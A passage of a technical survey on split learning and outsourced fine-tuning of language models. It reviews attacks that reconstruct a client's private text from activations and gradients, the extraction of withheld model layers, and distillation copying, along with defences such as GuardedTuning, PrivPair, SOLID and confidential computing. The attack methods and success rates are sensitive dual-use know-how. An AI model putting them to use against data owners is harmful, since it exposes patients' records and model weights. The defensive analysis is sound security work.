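Dividing the model at a deeper layer protects the client's text better, but by less than people had assumed. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested models in use against an attacker who knows all the weights. With a 32-layer Llama-2 model, they recovered 53% of short prompts word for word from the activations after layer 2, 27% after layer 24, and 4% after the last layer. They also recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 score of 86.88, where F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original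 tokens found.

Fan and Wang used a simpler attack on newer models, Qwen3 and Falcon3, again with full knowledge of the weights. On real questions from patients to doctors, the attack achieved ROUGE-L scores between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, was no harder to attack than the small ones. Dong and colleagues also found that a larger model was no harder to attack, using long prompts about mental health. Under the same attack settings, F1 was 78.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 88.3 for one with 70 billion.

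Training exposes more than use does, because gradients cross the network too. Politis and Pappas (2026) measured the difference in *LLM-Attack Suite*, using 32-token Wikipedia passages and GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, split after the sixth layer. An attacker with only the activations recovered 94.20% of tokens and 13.71% of whole passages. Adding the gradients that the server returns raised these to 97.38% and 37.77%. Whole-passage recovery rose more because small gains per token add up over a passage. If errors fell at random, an attacker who recovered 94.2% of tokens would get a 32-token passage entirely right about 15% of the time, and one who recovered 97.4% would do so about 43% of the time.

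How much an attacker can recover also depends on the kind of text. A simpler attack in the same study recovered about 63% of the Wikipedia text and 65% of source code, but every token of a set of made-up clinical notes. Those notes followed fixed templates, so the result is weak evidence about real records. Discharge letters do tend to be formulaic, though, so the hospital's may also be easier to recover than ordinary text.

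### Why adding noise doesn't solve it

The obvious defence is to distort the activations before sending them. Qin and colleagues tested several ways of doing this and reported both the tuned model's perplexity and the attack's score. With mild noise on the embeddings (the numbers that stand for each input token), perplexity was 32 and BiSR scored 91. With the strongest noise, perplexity rose to 139, at which point the model was no longer useful, and the best variant of the attack still scored 72. Adding noise directly to the activations worked somewhat better, lowering the score to 76 at a perplexity of 32. Dong and colleagues tested dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero. Even when dropout was strong enough to reduce Llama-3 to near-guessing on a multiple-choice exam, the recovered texts were still close in meaning to the originals.

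Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain why the trade-off is so poor for language models. The developer has its own copy of the last layers, which turn the backbone's activations into predictions of the next token, and those tokens are the hospital's private text. Any noise strong enough to spoil the developer's predictions also spoils the predictions the hospital is trying to improve. Fine-tuning worsens the leak, because the model reveals more of the hospital's letters as it gets better at predicting them. In their tests without a defence, the share of text the server could read this way rose during training.

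A defence can also look better than it is when the attack hasn't been adapted to it. Qin and colleagues trained one version of their reconstruction model on clean activations and another on noisy ones. Under the strongest embedding noise, the version trained on clean activations scored 28 and the one trained on noisy activations scored 52.

### GuardedTuning

In the designs that make up GuardedTuning, Shi and colleagues assume that the model owner knows the pre-trained weights, which is the right assumption for a developer. The online design is U-shaped split learning with two additions. One is an extra term in the training loss:

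L = L(f(x), y) + λ dCor(emb(x), θ(x))

f is the whole model, x is the text, and y is the labels. θ(x) stands for the activations that leave the client's first layers, and emb(x) for the embeddings that enter them. Distance correlation, dCor, is high when texts with similar embeddings also have similar activations. Training the first layers to reduce it makes their activations carry less information about the text. The weight λ was 5 in the tests.

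This takes time to work, so it gives little protection in the first steps of training. The other addition, rounding, protects those early steps. Each side rounds its numbers to 8 bits, or 256 levels, before sending them, except for the largest 1%. Rounding also cuts traffic by up to 73.7%.

In the gradient-free design, the client trains only the last layers. No gradients cross the network, so an attacker can't exploit them, but the first layers never adapt to the task. In the offline design, the client trains with an emulator, as in offsite-tuning, but it keeps its trained layers afterwards and exchanges activations with the real backbone whenever it uses the model.

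The table shows results for OPT-1.3B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The reconstruction columns give ROUGE-L scores for BiSR, so a lower score is better for the client.

| Design | Accuracy | Reconstruction in training | Reconstruction in use | Traffic in training | Original layers the client holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 56.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Plain split learning | 61.3% | 94.4 | 92.4 | 13.3 GB | 4 |
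| Offsite-tuning | 59.4% | no activations sent | 100 | 3.5 GB | 12 |
| Online | 60.2% | 41.1 | 30.5 | 4.1 GB | 4 |
| Gradient-free | 57.8% | 37.1 | 27.1 | 2.5 GB | 4 |
| Offline | 59.2% | no activations sent | 30.1 | 2.6 GB | 12 |

The online design looks worthwhile, since it cuts the reconstruction score from 94.4 to 41.1 and lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points. The gradient-free design is hard to recommend on this task, because it lowers the reconstruction score by only another 4 points and loses most of the benefit of tuning, with accuracy less than a point above the untuned model's. The offline design suits a hospital that cares most about its existing records, because nothing derived from them leaves the hospital during training. However, the developer has to hand over the emulator, and the paper's count of shared layers doesn't measure that risk.

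There are reasons to doubt that the attack score of 41.1 would hold up. Shi and colleagues prepared the attack on the layers as the developer first distributed them, and they don't report retraining it for layers whose activations the extra loss term has changed. The term comes from an older defence called NoPeek, which has worked much less well in other studies. On GPT2-large, Qin and colleagues found that a weak setting of NoPeek gave a perplexity of 5 and an attack score of 81. Strengthening it enough to lower the attack score to about 42 raised perplexity to 60. Jin and colleagues found that with Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, NoPeek left the BiSR attack's score at 0.97 out of 1 while the model's accuracy fell to zero. GuardedTuning instead measures distance by the angle between activations, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The protection was also weaker on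 the larger OPT-6.7B, where the attack scored 46.9 against the online design on the same questions.

Even if the score is right, it is hard to know what a ROUGE-L of 41 would mean for a patient. The attacker could have recovered the common words and missed the sensitive details, or the reverse. Politis and Pappas tested a different defence, which blends each activation with one from an earlier batch. It cut the recovery of whole passages to at most 1.48%, but the attacker still recovered between 48% and 66% of the names. A hospital evaluating any of these designs should count the names and diagnoses recovered rather than measure average overlap. It should also run the same attack without the defence, as Politis and Pappas require before passing a defence, because an attack that fails without the defence can't show that the defence works.

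### Giving the client a secret of its own

Jin and colleagues assume an even better-informed server. It knows all the weights, including the client's latest changes to the released layers after every training step. Their defence, PrivPair, adds two small networks that never leave the client. The first disguises the activations before they go to the server:

s′ = s + h₁(s)

Here s is the output of the client's first layers and h₁ is a small trained network. The server runs the backbone on s′ as usual and returns the result. The second network uses that result and the change s′ − s, which only the client knows, to approximate what the backbone would have produced from s. The client then runs the last layers on this approximation. It trains both networks beforehand on public text, the first to make the server's copy of the last layers predict poorly and the second to recover the backbone's output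 for s. The backbone stays frozen because updates to it would fit the disguised activations and be useless afterwards.

With undefended split learning on Llama-3.1-8B, BiSR recovered private texts from three datasets with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 (ROUGE-1 counts shared words). PrivPair reduced the scores to between 0.04 and 0.27. On Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, the untuned model classified 54.3% correctly, the undefended tuned model 70.9% and the PrivPair model 66.4%. Adding noise to the embeddings instead gave 62.4% accuracy, and BiSR still scored 0.96. PrivPair made training about 40% longer, mostly because of the preparation at the start, so the percentage increase would be smaller in a longer run.

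This is the best result among the defences here, but the protection depends on the server never obtaining known texts paired with their disguised activations. Jin and colleagues trained BiSR's reconstruction model on undisguised activations and didn't retrain it against the disguise. They argue that a real attacker couldn't do so, because retraining would require such pairs and the disguising network stays with the client. Several other attacks scored exactly 0.0000 against PrivPair, which is suspiciously low, because a guess made up of common English words would normally share a few with the original. The zeros suggest that these attacks broke down completely, which is weaker evidence of protection than a capable attack recovering nothing.

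PrivPair also protects only part of what the hospital exposes. The client uploads its updated layers to the server at the end of each round, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on those updates to other defences. After training, the server holds a complete model that works without the two networks, so any new patients' notes the hospital then sends to it are not disguised.

Fan and Wang's defence, PriPert, is designed for a model in use. It also assumes that the server knows all the weights, so the client has no secret layers. It adds noise in the directions that cause the largest reconstruction errors, while trying to limit the harm to the model's answers. This noise disrupted reconstruction more than the same amount of random noise did.

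### Does it help if the backbone is secret?

Nearly all these tests used open models, because researchers need the weights to run them. A closed model doesn't leak less to its own developer, who knows the weights, so a test that gives the attacker an open model's weights reproduces the developer's position fairly accurately.

Against anyone else, not knowing the weights does make a difference. Qin and colleagues included an older attack that has a copy of the client's architecture without the pre-trained weights. The fairest comparison is with the first stage of BiSR, which works from the same activations but has those weights. These are the ROUGE-L scores for LLaMA2-chat-7B:

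| Private text | Without the weights | With the weights, first stage | Full BiSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, scored on sensitive details | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 65.1 | 92.6 |
| School mathematics | 42.3 | 85.4 | 96.0 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 32.6 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia | 47.2 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

A score of 50 still exposes far too much of a medical record. The older attack scored higher on GPT2-large, between 64 and 86. Dong and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks the weights but can run their own texts through the model and see the activations. This attack reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens when the attacker's texts resembled the victim's, but it failed to produce anything meaningful on long programming prompts when they didn't. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection against an outsider with no access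 to the model, but much less against one who can run texts through it.

Keeping the backbone secret does little to protect the hospital's data. The text passes through only released layers before the hospital first sends anything to the server, and only released layers lie between the server's last output and the labels. Every client receives these layers, so if the developer serves twenty hospitals, each of them holds the starting weights that BiSR needs. To attack another hospital, it would also have to intercept that hospital's traffic, which ordinary network encryption should prevent. The hospital would be better protected if the developer didn't know part of the calculation, as in PrivPair.

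If the developer rents its server from a cloud company that can read the machine's memory, a closed model gives the hospital no more protection from that company than an open one.

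## Can the withheld layers be rebuilt from what the client sees?

In split learning, the hospital chooses what goes into the backbone, sees the activations that come out, and receives gradients that have passed through every hidden layer. In offsite-tuning, it holds an emulator made from the backbone's layers. Model extraction means using such material to rebuild the layers the developer withheld. Researchers have tested model extraction much less than the recovery of the client's text.

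### Stolen weights and lookalikes

An attacker can try to recover the hidden weights, or train a new model that behaves like the hidden one but contains none of its weights. Losing the weights is worse for the developer, because the attacker then has a copy that the developer can't monitor and that can do everything the original can, including tasks nobody thought to test. An imitation is usually good only at the kind of work it was trained to copy, but that may be all a customer wants, and then the developer loses the sale.

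Exact recovery is easy only for very simple models. If a single linear layer calculates f(x) = Wᵀx, the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀ, so one gradient reveals the whole layer. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, note that gradients alone do not determine the weights once there are two layers with a nonlinear step between them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, cite an attack that recovered the hidden size and entire output layer of a large closed production model, which is still far less than a backbone of dozens of layers.

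Practical attacks therefore aim for a copy that behaves like the original. Researchers score it by accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, and by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree, mistakes included. An attacker can also use a high-fidelity copy to search for inputs that fool the original. Li and colleagues used copies of an image classifier to make altered pictures with one standard method. When the copy had to replace only two withheld layers, 82.7% of the pictures also fooled the original, compared with 37.7% when it had to replace eight.

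### An image classifier with its last layers hidden

Li and colleagues studied the two-part form of split federated learning, with one client as the attacker. This client knows the weights of the released layers and the structure of the hidden layers, but not the hidden layers' weights. The server returns gradients but no predictions. The researchers chose this restriction because older attacks had worked very well whenever the client could see predictions.

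The attack has five variants, which differ mainly in the data the client has. Two need no real data and use gradients for made-up inputs. One uses gradients for pictures from a similar public dataset. In the last two, the client has some of the real training pictures, and only one of these variants uses gradients.

The main test used VGG-11, a classifier with 11 layers, on the ten kinds of picture in CIFAR-10. The original model was 91.9% accurate, and guessing would give 10%. These are the copies' accuracies when the server's layers were already trained and stayed practically fixed:

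| What the client has | 2 layers hidden | 5 layers hidden | 8 layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real data, gradients (better of two variants) | 91.9% | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| Similar public pictures, gradients | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 training pictures, gradients | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,000 training pictures, no gradients | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| 1,000 training pictures, no released layers | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

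With five layers hidden, the best copy scored within about one point of the original and agreed with it on 94.8% of pictures. It was built without gradients, so a server could not have stopped it by blurring or withholding them. The released layers helped most. A copy built from the same 1,000 pictures scored 90.8% with them and 49.6% without them.

The variant in which the client trains locally on its own pictures is also the hardest to catch, because the client can follow the protocol perfectly. The variants without real data send the server invented inputs, which cryptographers class as malicious behaviour. These inputs also lowered the shared model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points when the clients were training a model from scratch.

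Training from scratch made the gradient-based variants much weaker, because the hidden weights kept changing during the attack. With five layers hidden, the better of the two variants that use no real data fell from 84.9% to 40.0%. Fine-tuning is easier to attack because the backbone is usually frozen or changes only slightly.

Hiding more layers protects the model, but Li and colleagues found that when the client holds fewer layers, the server can reconstruct the client's pictures more accurately. They therefore consider it impractical to hide a large part of the model. For language models, however, Dong and colleagues' attacks suggest that holding more layers gives a hospital only modest protection, so the developer has less reason to release them.

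As a defence, the researchers tried a penalty that keeps the weights in the client's layers small, so that those layers carry less useful information. With five layers hidden, the mildest penalty lowered the copy's accuracy from 90.2% to 87.5% and the original's from 91.7% to 90.4%. The strongest penalty lowered them to 76.5% and 85.0%. Few owners would give up almost seven points of their own model's accuracy to lower a copy's by about 14.

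The 90% figure is weak evidence about how well a language model's hidden layers could be rebuilt. VGG-11 has ten possible labels, so 1,000 random pictures supply about a hundred examples of each. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a hospital's letters cover a tiny part of what it can do. The test also hid the end of the network, after the released layers had done much of the processing. Split learning normally hides a larger share, such as 20 of the 24 layers of OPT-1.3B.

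The attack also worked less well on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the copy with five replaced layers was more than 20 points less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, the gap was about 10 points with only two layers hidden. The result is more worrying for narrow uses, because a hospital that wanted a language model only to sort letters into ten categories would be in much the same position as the attacker in this test.

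### Releasing most of the model and hiding a few layers

Huang's group asked how few layers an owner needs to hide. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*, their 2024 workshop paper, introduced the method as EX-Priv and claimed that hiding one well-chosen layer of Llama2-7B resisted extraction about as well as hiding all 32. A longer draft the same year extended the tests to five models and renamed the method SCARA. The final version, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), calls it SOLID.

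The arrangement reverses split learning. The customer receives nearly the whole model and can fine-tune it, while the owner withholds only the first layer or two. In SCARA, the customer uses the withheld layers over the network. This would be awkward for the hospital because those layers take the text itself as input, so the developer would receive every letter in readable form. SOLID instead puts the withheld layers in secure hardware on the customer's premises. The letters then stay at the hospital, but the secrecy of the weights depends on that hardware.

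Intuitively, hiding the first layers should protect a model better than hiding the last ones. If the last layers are hidden, the customer can calculate their exact inputs and only has to learn the final step. If the first layers are hidden, the customer can't produce the activations that the released layers depend on. Any error in the replacement then passes through all the released layers, which were trained on different activations.

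### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues back this intuition with a theorem about a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer performs only attention:

φᵢ(X) = X + softmax( XQᵢ(XKᵢ)ᵀ / (√d_Q ‖X‖²) ) X

X has one row of numbers for each token, Qᵢ and Kᵢ are the layer's weights, and d_Q is the number of columns in each. Softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to one, so the second term gives each token a weighted average over all the tokens. The theorem assumes infinitely many layers and weights that stay below a fixed size. The owner hides one layer, a fraction α of the way through the model, and the attacker has an exact copy of every other layer.

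In the proof, each layer doubles whatever the tokens have in common. It multiplies the differences between them by at most 1 + β, where β is a number below 1 that depends on the size limit. After enough layers the common part can overwhelm the differences, so that every token ends up with the same row of numbers and the output no longer reflects the text. The turning point is

α* = log₂( 2 / (1 + β) )

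If β were 0.5, for example, α* would be about 0.42. When the withheld layer comes before that point, almost any error in the attacker's version of it, however small, makes the output collapse. After that point, some models' output doesn't collapse, whatever the attacker gets wrong in the layer.

This result covers a much simpler case than a real model. Real layers also have feed-forward parts, which hold most of their weights, and the models tested had between 24 and 80 layers. The proof also treats the eigenvectors of the attention matrix as perpendicular to one another, as they are for symmetric matrices, but attention matrices generally aren't symmetric.

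A more basic problem is that the theorem's argument applies equally to right and wrong layers, so it implies that the original model would collapse too, unless its weights happened to be among the negligible set of exceptions. Small errors in the early layers of a real model are also mostly harmless. Huang and colleagues themselves fine-tuned Llama2-70B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which puts a small error into nearly every weight, and the model still worked well. The theorem is best read as a reason to run experiments, which have to supply the evidence for SOLID.

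### What happened in real models

The attackers in these experiments could query the model and knew the released weights. They replaced the hidden layers with randomly initialized ones, then trained on about 51,000 questions and instructions with answers. In one version they trained the whole model, in another only the replacement layers, and in a third they also used the hidden layers' output activations. Huang and colleagues tested the copies on sixteen benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, general knowledge, code and mathematics. For each benchmark they calculated a distillation ratio, the copy's score divided by the original's, and then averaged the ratios.

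The table shows the average ratio when the attacker trained the whole model. Lower is better for the owner.

| Model | Layers SOLID hides | SOLID | Everything hidden | Only the last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | First 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | First of 32 | 25.3% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | First of 32 | 22.5% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | First 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

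Copies of the fifth model, the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, kept 35.0% of the original's average score with the first two of 24 layers hidden and 33.8% with everything hidden. These percentages are the copies' average score divided by the original's, which gives somewhat higher figures than averaging the ratios of the individual scores.

The Llama2-70B copy performed about as well as random guessing. The 22% ratio is above zero only because guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't mean that the copy has a fifth of the original's abilities. On PIQA, where each question has two possible answers, the copy scored 50.5%, compared with 80.7% for the original. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, it scored 23.2%. It solved no programming tasks and almost no mathematics problems.

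Which layers the owner hides matters far more than how many. Hiding the last two layers of Llama2-70B instead of the first two raised the ratio from 21.7% to 74.9%. On Llama2-7B, increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 barely raised the ratio against SOLID, from 25.3% to 25.8%, but raised it from 86.5% to 96.9% when only the last layer was hidden.

The researchers also hid a single layer at different depths in the model. In Llama2-7B, the copy kept about 31% of the average score when the hidden layer was among the first few, the same as with everything hidden. It kept 37% with layer 16 hidden (counting from zero), 51% with layer 20 and 86% with layer 30. The transition is therefore gradual, and its position varies a great deal between models. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, the copy's share of the score stayed near 30% until about layer 20. In Phi-2, where the owner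 hid layers in pairs, it rose from 29% for the first pair to 56% for the second. An owner who hid Phi-2's second pair because the same choice worked on Llama would lose most of the protection.

Hiding only part of a layer can fail too. When only the attention matrices in Llama2-7B's first layer were hidden, which hold about 1% of the model's parameters, the copy kept 56% of the average score. Hiding the whole layer reduced this to 29%.

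Customers lose very little performance under SOLID. After fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama2-7B scored 46.5% with its first layer hidden, 47.6% with everything released, and 36.9% with everything hidden. On a set of finance tasks, the corresponding scores were 82.0%, 84.1%, and 38.7%.

### Predicting which layers to hide

Training a copy for every possible choice of hidden layers would take a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues use a shortcut called distillation difficulty. They fill the hidden layers with random numbers and measure the model's average loss before any training. A high loss means the model performs badly without the right layers, which they take as a sign that an attacker will struggle to repair it. SOLID looks for the smallest set of hidden layers that should keep the copy's ratio within 5% of its value when every layer is hidden.

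Hiding the first layer of Llama2-7B gives a score of 11.1, compared with 11.2 for hiding everything and 3.1 for hiding layer 30. Without its real first layer, the model does worse than one that gives each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability, which would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4.

On Llama2-7B, the score correlated closely with the outcome of the attacks (−0.98), but it was less dependable on other models. On Mistral-7B, hiding layer 20 and hiding layer 26 gave nearly the same score (10.45 and 10.34), yet the copies kept 30% and 50% of the original's average score, respectively. On OPT-350M, a much smaller model, the correlation was weak and the best layers to hide were in the middle, so SOLID couldn't find the smallest safe set. The score measures how damaged a model is at the start of an attack, and some badly damaged models are easy to repair. An owner should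 use it to narrow down the options, then test the final choice with real attacks.

### How strong were the attacks?

The claim that SOLID is "as safe as hiding everything" relies on a weak baseline. In that comparison, the attacker trains a complete model from random weights on 51,000 examples, which could not produce a useful language model. Someone imitating a closed model normally starts from an open model that already works, as the distillation studies from 2026 do. The baseline therefore understates the risk to a fully hidden model, and matching it is little evidence of how SOLID would do against a better-equipped attacker.

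Copies that do no better than guessing also suggest that the training broke down completely. The theory of hidden early layers predicts this, but an attack badly suited to the problem would produce the same result. The evidence would be more convincing if an attack that made clear progress on a partly hidden model had stalled as the owner hid more of it.

In one of the arrangements used for comparison, which resembles ordinary split learning, the customer holds the first six layers, and the owner hides the rest and adds noise to the outputs. Copies kept between 21.8% and 24.4% on the four models in the table, again about the level of guessing. Of these tests, this is the closest to the hospital's case, and the result is encouraging for the developer, though the same doubts about the attack apply. Neither Li's group nor Huang's gave the attacker an emulator, so these tests don't cover offsite-tuning,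 and Xiao and colleagues' question of whether someone could rebuild the backbone from an emulator remains open.

### Three ways to measure model privacy

Papers on outsourced fine-tuning measure a model's secrecy by the performance gap between the emulator and the plug-in model, by the number of layers the owner hides, or by how well an extraction attack works. These measures can give very different results. Hiding two layers of Llama2-70B let an attacker recover either 22% or 75% of the original model's performance, depending on which two were hidden. The number of hidden layers therefore can't reliably rank two designs by secrecy, and is useful mainly as a record of what has left the owner's machines.

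The gap shows only whether an honest client has a reason to come back. A client trying to close the gap would do more than ordinary fine-tuning.

Extraction tests deal with the threat directly, but they only give a minimum. If A is the set of attacks that someone has tried, the test reports

measured leak = the best result in A ≤ the best result of any possible attack

A successful attack therefore proves that the arrangement leaks, but when one attack fails, another may still work. In the VGG-11 study, with eight layers hidden, the copies made by five attack variants scored from 12.5% to 71.3%, where guessing gives 10%. A researcher who had tried only the weakest variant would have concluded that the hidden layers were safe.

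Defences in neighbouring fields have also repeatedly seemed sound against fixed attacks, then failed against attacks designed with them in mind. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples among defences against manipulated images and against attempts to persuade a model to break its rules.

Even so, extraction is the measure a model owner should care about most, provided results are reported with a description of what the attacker had. For the hospital, that would include which layers it holds, how many queries it may send, and whether it receives text, probabilities or activations. A useful baseline would be the best model the hospital could build from an open model and its own letters. If the copy is no better than that, the hospital has gained very little from access to the released layers.

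### Copying the answers

None of these arrangements can stop someone who can query the tuned model from collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is distillation, which Xiao and colleagues used to improve their emulators, but here the owner of the copied model hasn't agreed to it. Distillation doesn't require access to the hidden weights, so keeping the backbone secret doesn't prevent it. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models in this way, a charge that remains disputed.

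Providers have responded partly by returning less information. According to Libon and colleagues, many have restricted access to token probabilities because these help with extraction, and OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In three-part split learning, the developer can't restrict the probabilities because the hospital calculates them itself in the last layers. Even if a developer withholds them from the public, its fine-tuning customers would still have them.

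Some newer defences alter the answers themselves. Antidistillation sampling slightly changes a model's choice of words so that the text is less useful for training an imitator. In its original evaluation, it lowered the imitator's accuracy by about 40% and the model's own by 20%. Libon and colleagues retested it against attackers defined by how many queries they can make, how many different prompts they can use, and which features of the interface they can access. After some simple tidying of the collected text, even the weakest attacker they considered, with one query per prompt and no special access, did significantly better than the original evaluation had reported. They argue that "this defence works" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the attacker.

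*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap in the usual tests, which measure the imitator straight after distillation. A serious competitor would keep training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After this step, imitators that had learned from text with low or mild antidistillation changes did almost as well as those that had learned from normal text. These settings had reduced the original model's performance by 10% and 30%, so the defense would have hurt paying customers more than the imitator.

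Summarizing the reasoning gave little more protection. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with open models, whose full reasoning was available for comparison. Imitators trained on reasoning rebuilt from summaries eventually improved about as much as those trained on the original reasoning. The imitators had at most 3 billion parameters and the tasks were mostly mathematics, so the result may not carry over fully to large models or to writing discharge letters. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the answers. Discharge letters can't be checked this way, so an imitator might depend more on the quality of the text it copies.

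The remaining defences are query limits and monitoring for odd behaviour, which work best against strangers who need many answers on every subject. The hospital is a known customer with a narrow task. If it drafts 10,000 letters a year with the tuned model, it will have 10,000 prompts with matching answers after one year, without having sent a suspicious query. The contract is the main thing stopping it from training a replacement on them.

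## What does confidential computing promise the owner of the weights?

The methods described so far mostly protect a model by keeping part of it away from the data owner. Confidential computing leaves the model whole and is meant to make it safe to run on a machine that someone else controls. The developer and the hospital could rent a cloud server, send it an encrypted model and encrypted letters, and train the model there without the cloud company being able to read either.

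Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a program has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them at a useful speed. The decrypted weights then sit in the server's memory, where the cloud company can normally read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to prevent this.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. The software that runs them, the hypervisor, can normally read and change everything in their memory. AMD and Intel sell server processors that can run confidential virtual machines, which block this access. AMD's technology is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. They differ in detail but work in broadly the same way.

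*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version of confidential computing. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips, using a different key for each virtual machine. A small separate processor on the same chip creates the keys, and the hypervisor cannot read them. The hardware also detects attempts to swap, move or replay pieces of encrypted memory, which encryption alone wouldn't prevent.

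Encrypted memory is of little use if the cloud company can put its own program there. As the virtual machine starts, the chip therefore calculates a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number that changes completely if a single byte of the data changes. For each page of memory it loads, the chip calculates

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

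Each SHA-384 digest depends on the one before, so the final value depends on every page and the order in which the chip loaded them. The measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later, such as files from a disk or code from the network. A training script would often arrive that way, so the measurement is evidence about the training only if the measured software checks the script against a known hash before running it.

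The virtual machine can then request an attestation report, about a kilobyte of data containing the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings. The chip signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into the chip during manufacture, and AMD's certificates confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The virtual machine also chooses 64 bytes of the report, which can hold a hash of a newly created public key and a random number from the model owner. The public key ties the report to one running program, and the random number proves that the report is fresh.

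The remaining steps, which determine who gets the weights, follow the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. The model owner stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a key service, a program that releases keys under fixed rules.

1. The program in the TEE sends the key service its attestation report and its public key.
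2. The key service checks the signature and certificates, the firmware version, and that debugging is off, since debug mode would let the host look inside.
3. It compares the measurement with the value the owner calculated in advance for the approved software.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key with the program's public key and sends it back. Only the program can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

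To calculate the expected measurement, the owner must rebuild the approved software byte for byte. A different timestamp in one file would change the measurement.

The key service can be a weak point, depending on where it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the cloud company's own key service the most convenient choice, but the company could bypass the service's rules, and an intruder in the owner's cloud account could rewrite them. The owner can avoid this by running the service on its own machines, but then it has to build a secure service and protect the connection to the cloud. The owner can also run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the two highest of RAND's five security levels for weights effectively require running the service inside the TEE.

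### Extending the boundary to GPUs

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and continued it in its Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU can't provide the protection without a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine and agrees on secret keys with the GPU.

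The host could tap the connection between the processor and the GPU, so both encrypt the data they send over it. They exchange the encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both can access. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also describes a newer standard, TDISP, which would make the bounce buffer unnecessary by giving the GPU direct access to the protected memory. Both the processor and the GPU have to support TDISP.

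Each GPU also has a private key that NVIDIA built into the chip, and can produce a signed report on its firmware and settings. The model owner therefore needs valid evidence from both the processor and the GPU before releasing the weights. NVIDIA publishes reference values to compare with the GPU's report.

The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that confidential mode controls access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every use would be too slow. This memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU, so NVIDIA's design relies on the package being very hard to open and probe.

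A large model needs several GPUs, and the links between them also carry sensitive data. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but NVIDIA says it leaves the links unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell systems can encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. An owner that asks only for "confidential GPUs" could therefore get eight Hopper chips that exchange weights and gradients unencrypted, so its approval rules should name the GPU generation and the mode.

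### Why both owners must approve the training program

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers inference, meaning the use of a finished model, and explicitly excludes fine-tuning. Its three parties still match the developer, the hospital and the cloud company, and each treats the other two as possible attackers.

In this design, the program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. It receives the weights from the model owner and prompts from the data owner, decrypts both, and runs the model. Since the program can read everything, both owners depend on it doing nothing else with the data. All parties therefore need to be able to audit the source code.

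They also need to know that the running program came from that source. If the developer builds the program alone, the hospital can't rule out a hidden function that copies prompts. If the cloud company builds it, the developer can't rule out one that copies the weights. The most direct solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source separately and checks that the results are identical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest comparing the finished program with its source using analysis tools, or relying on a trusted third party's build.

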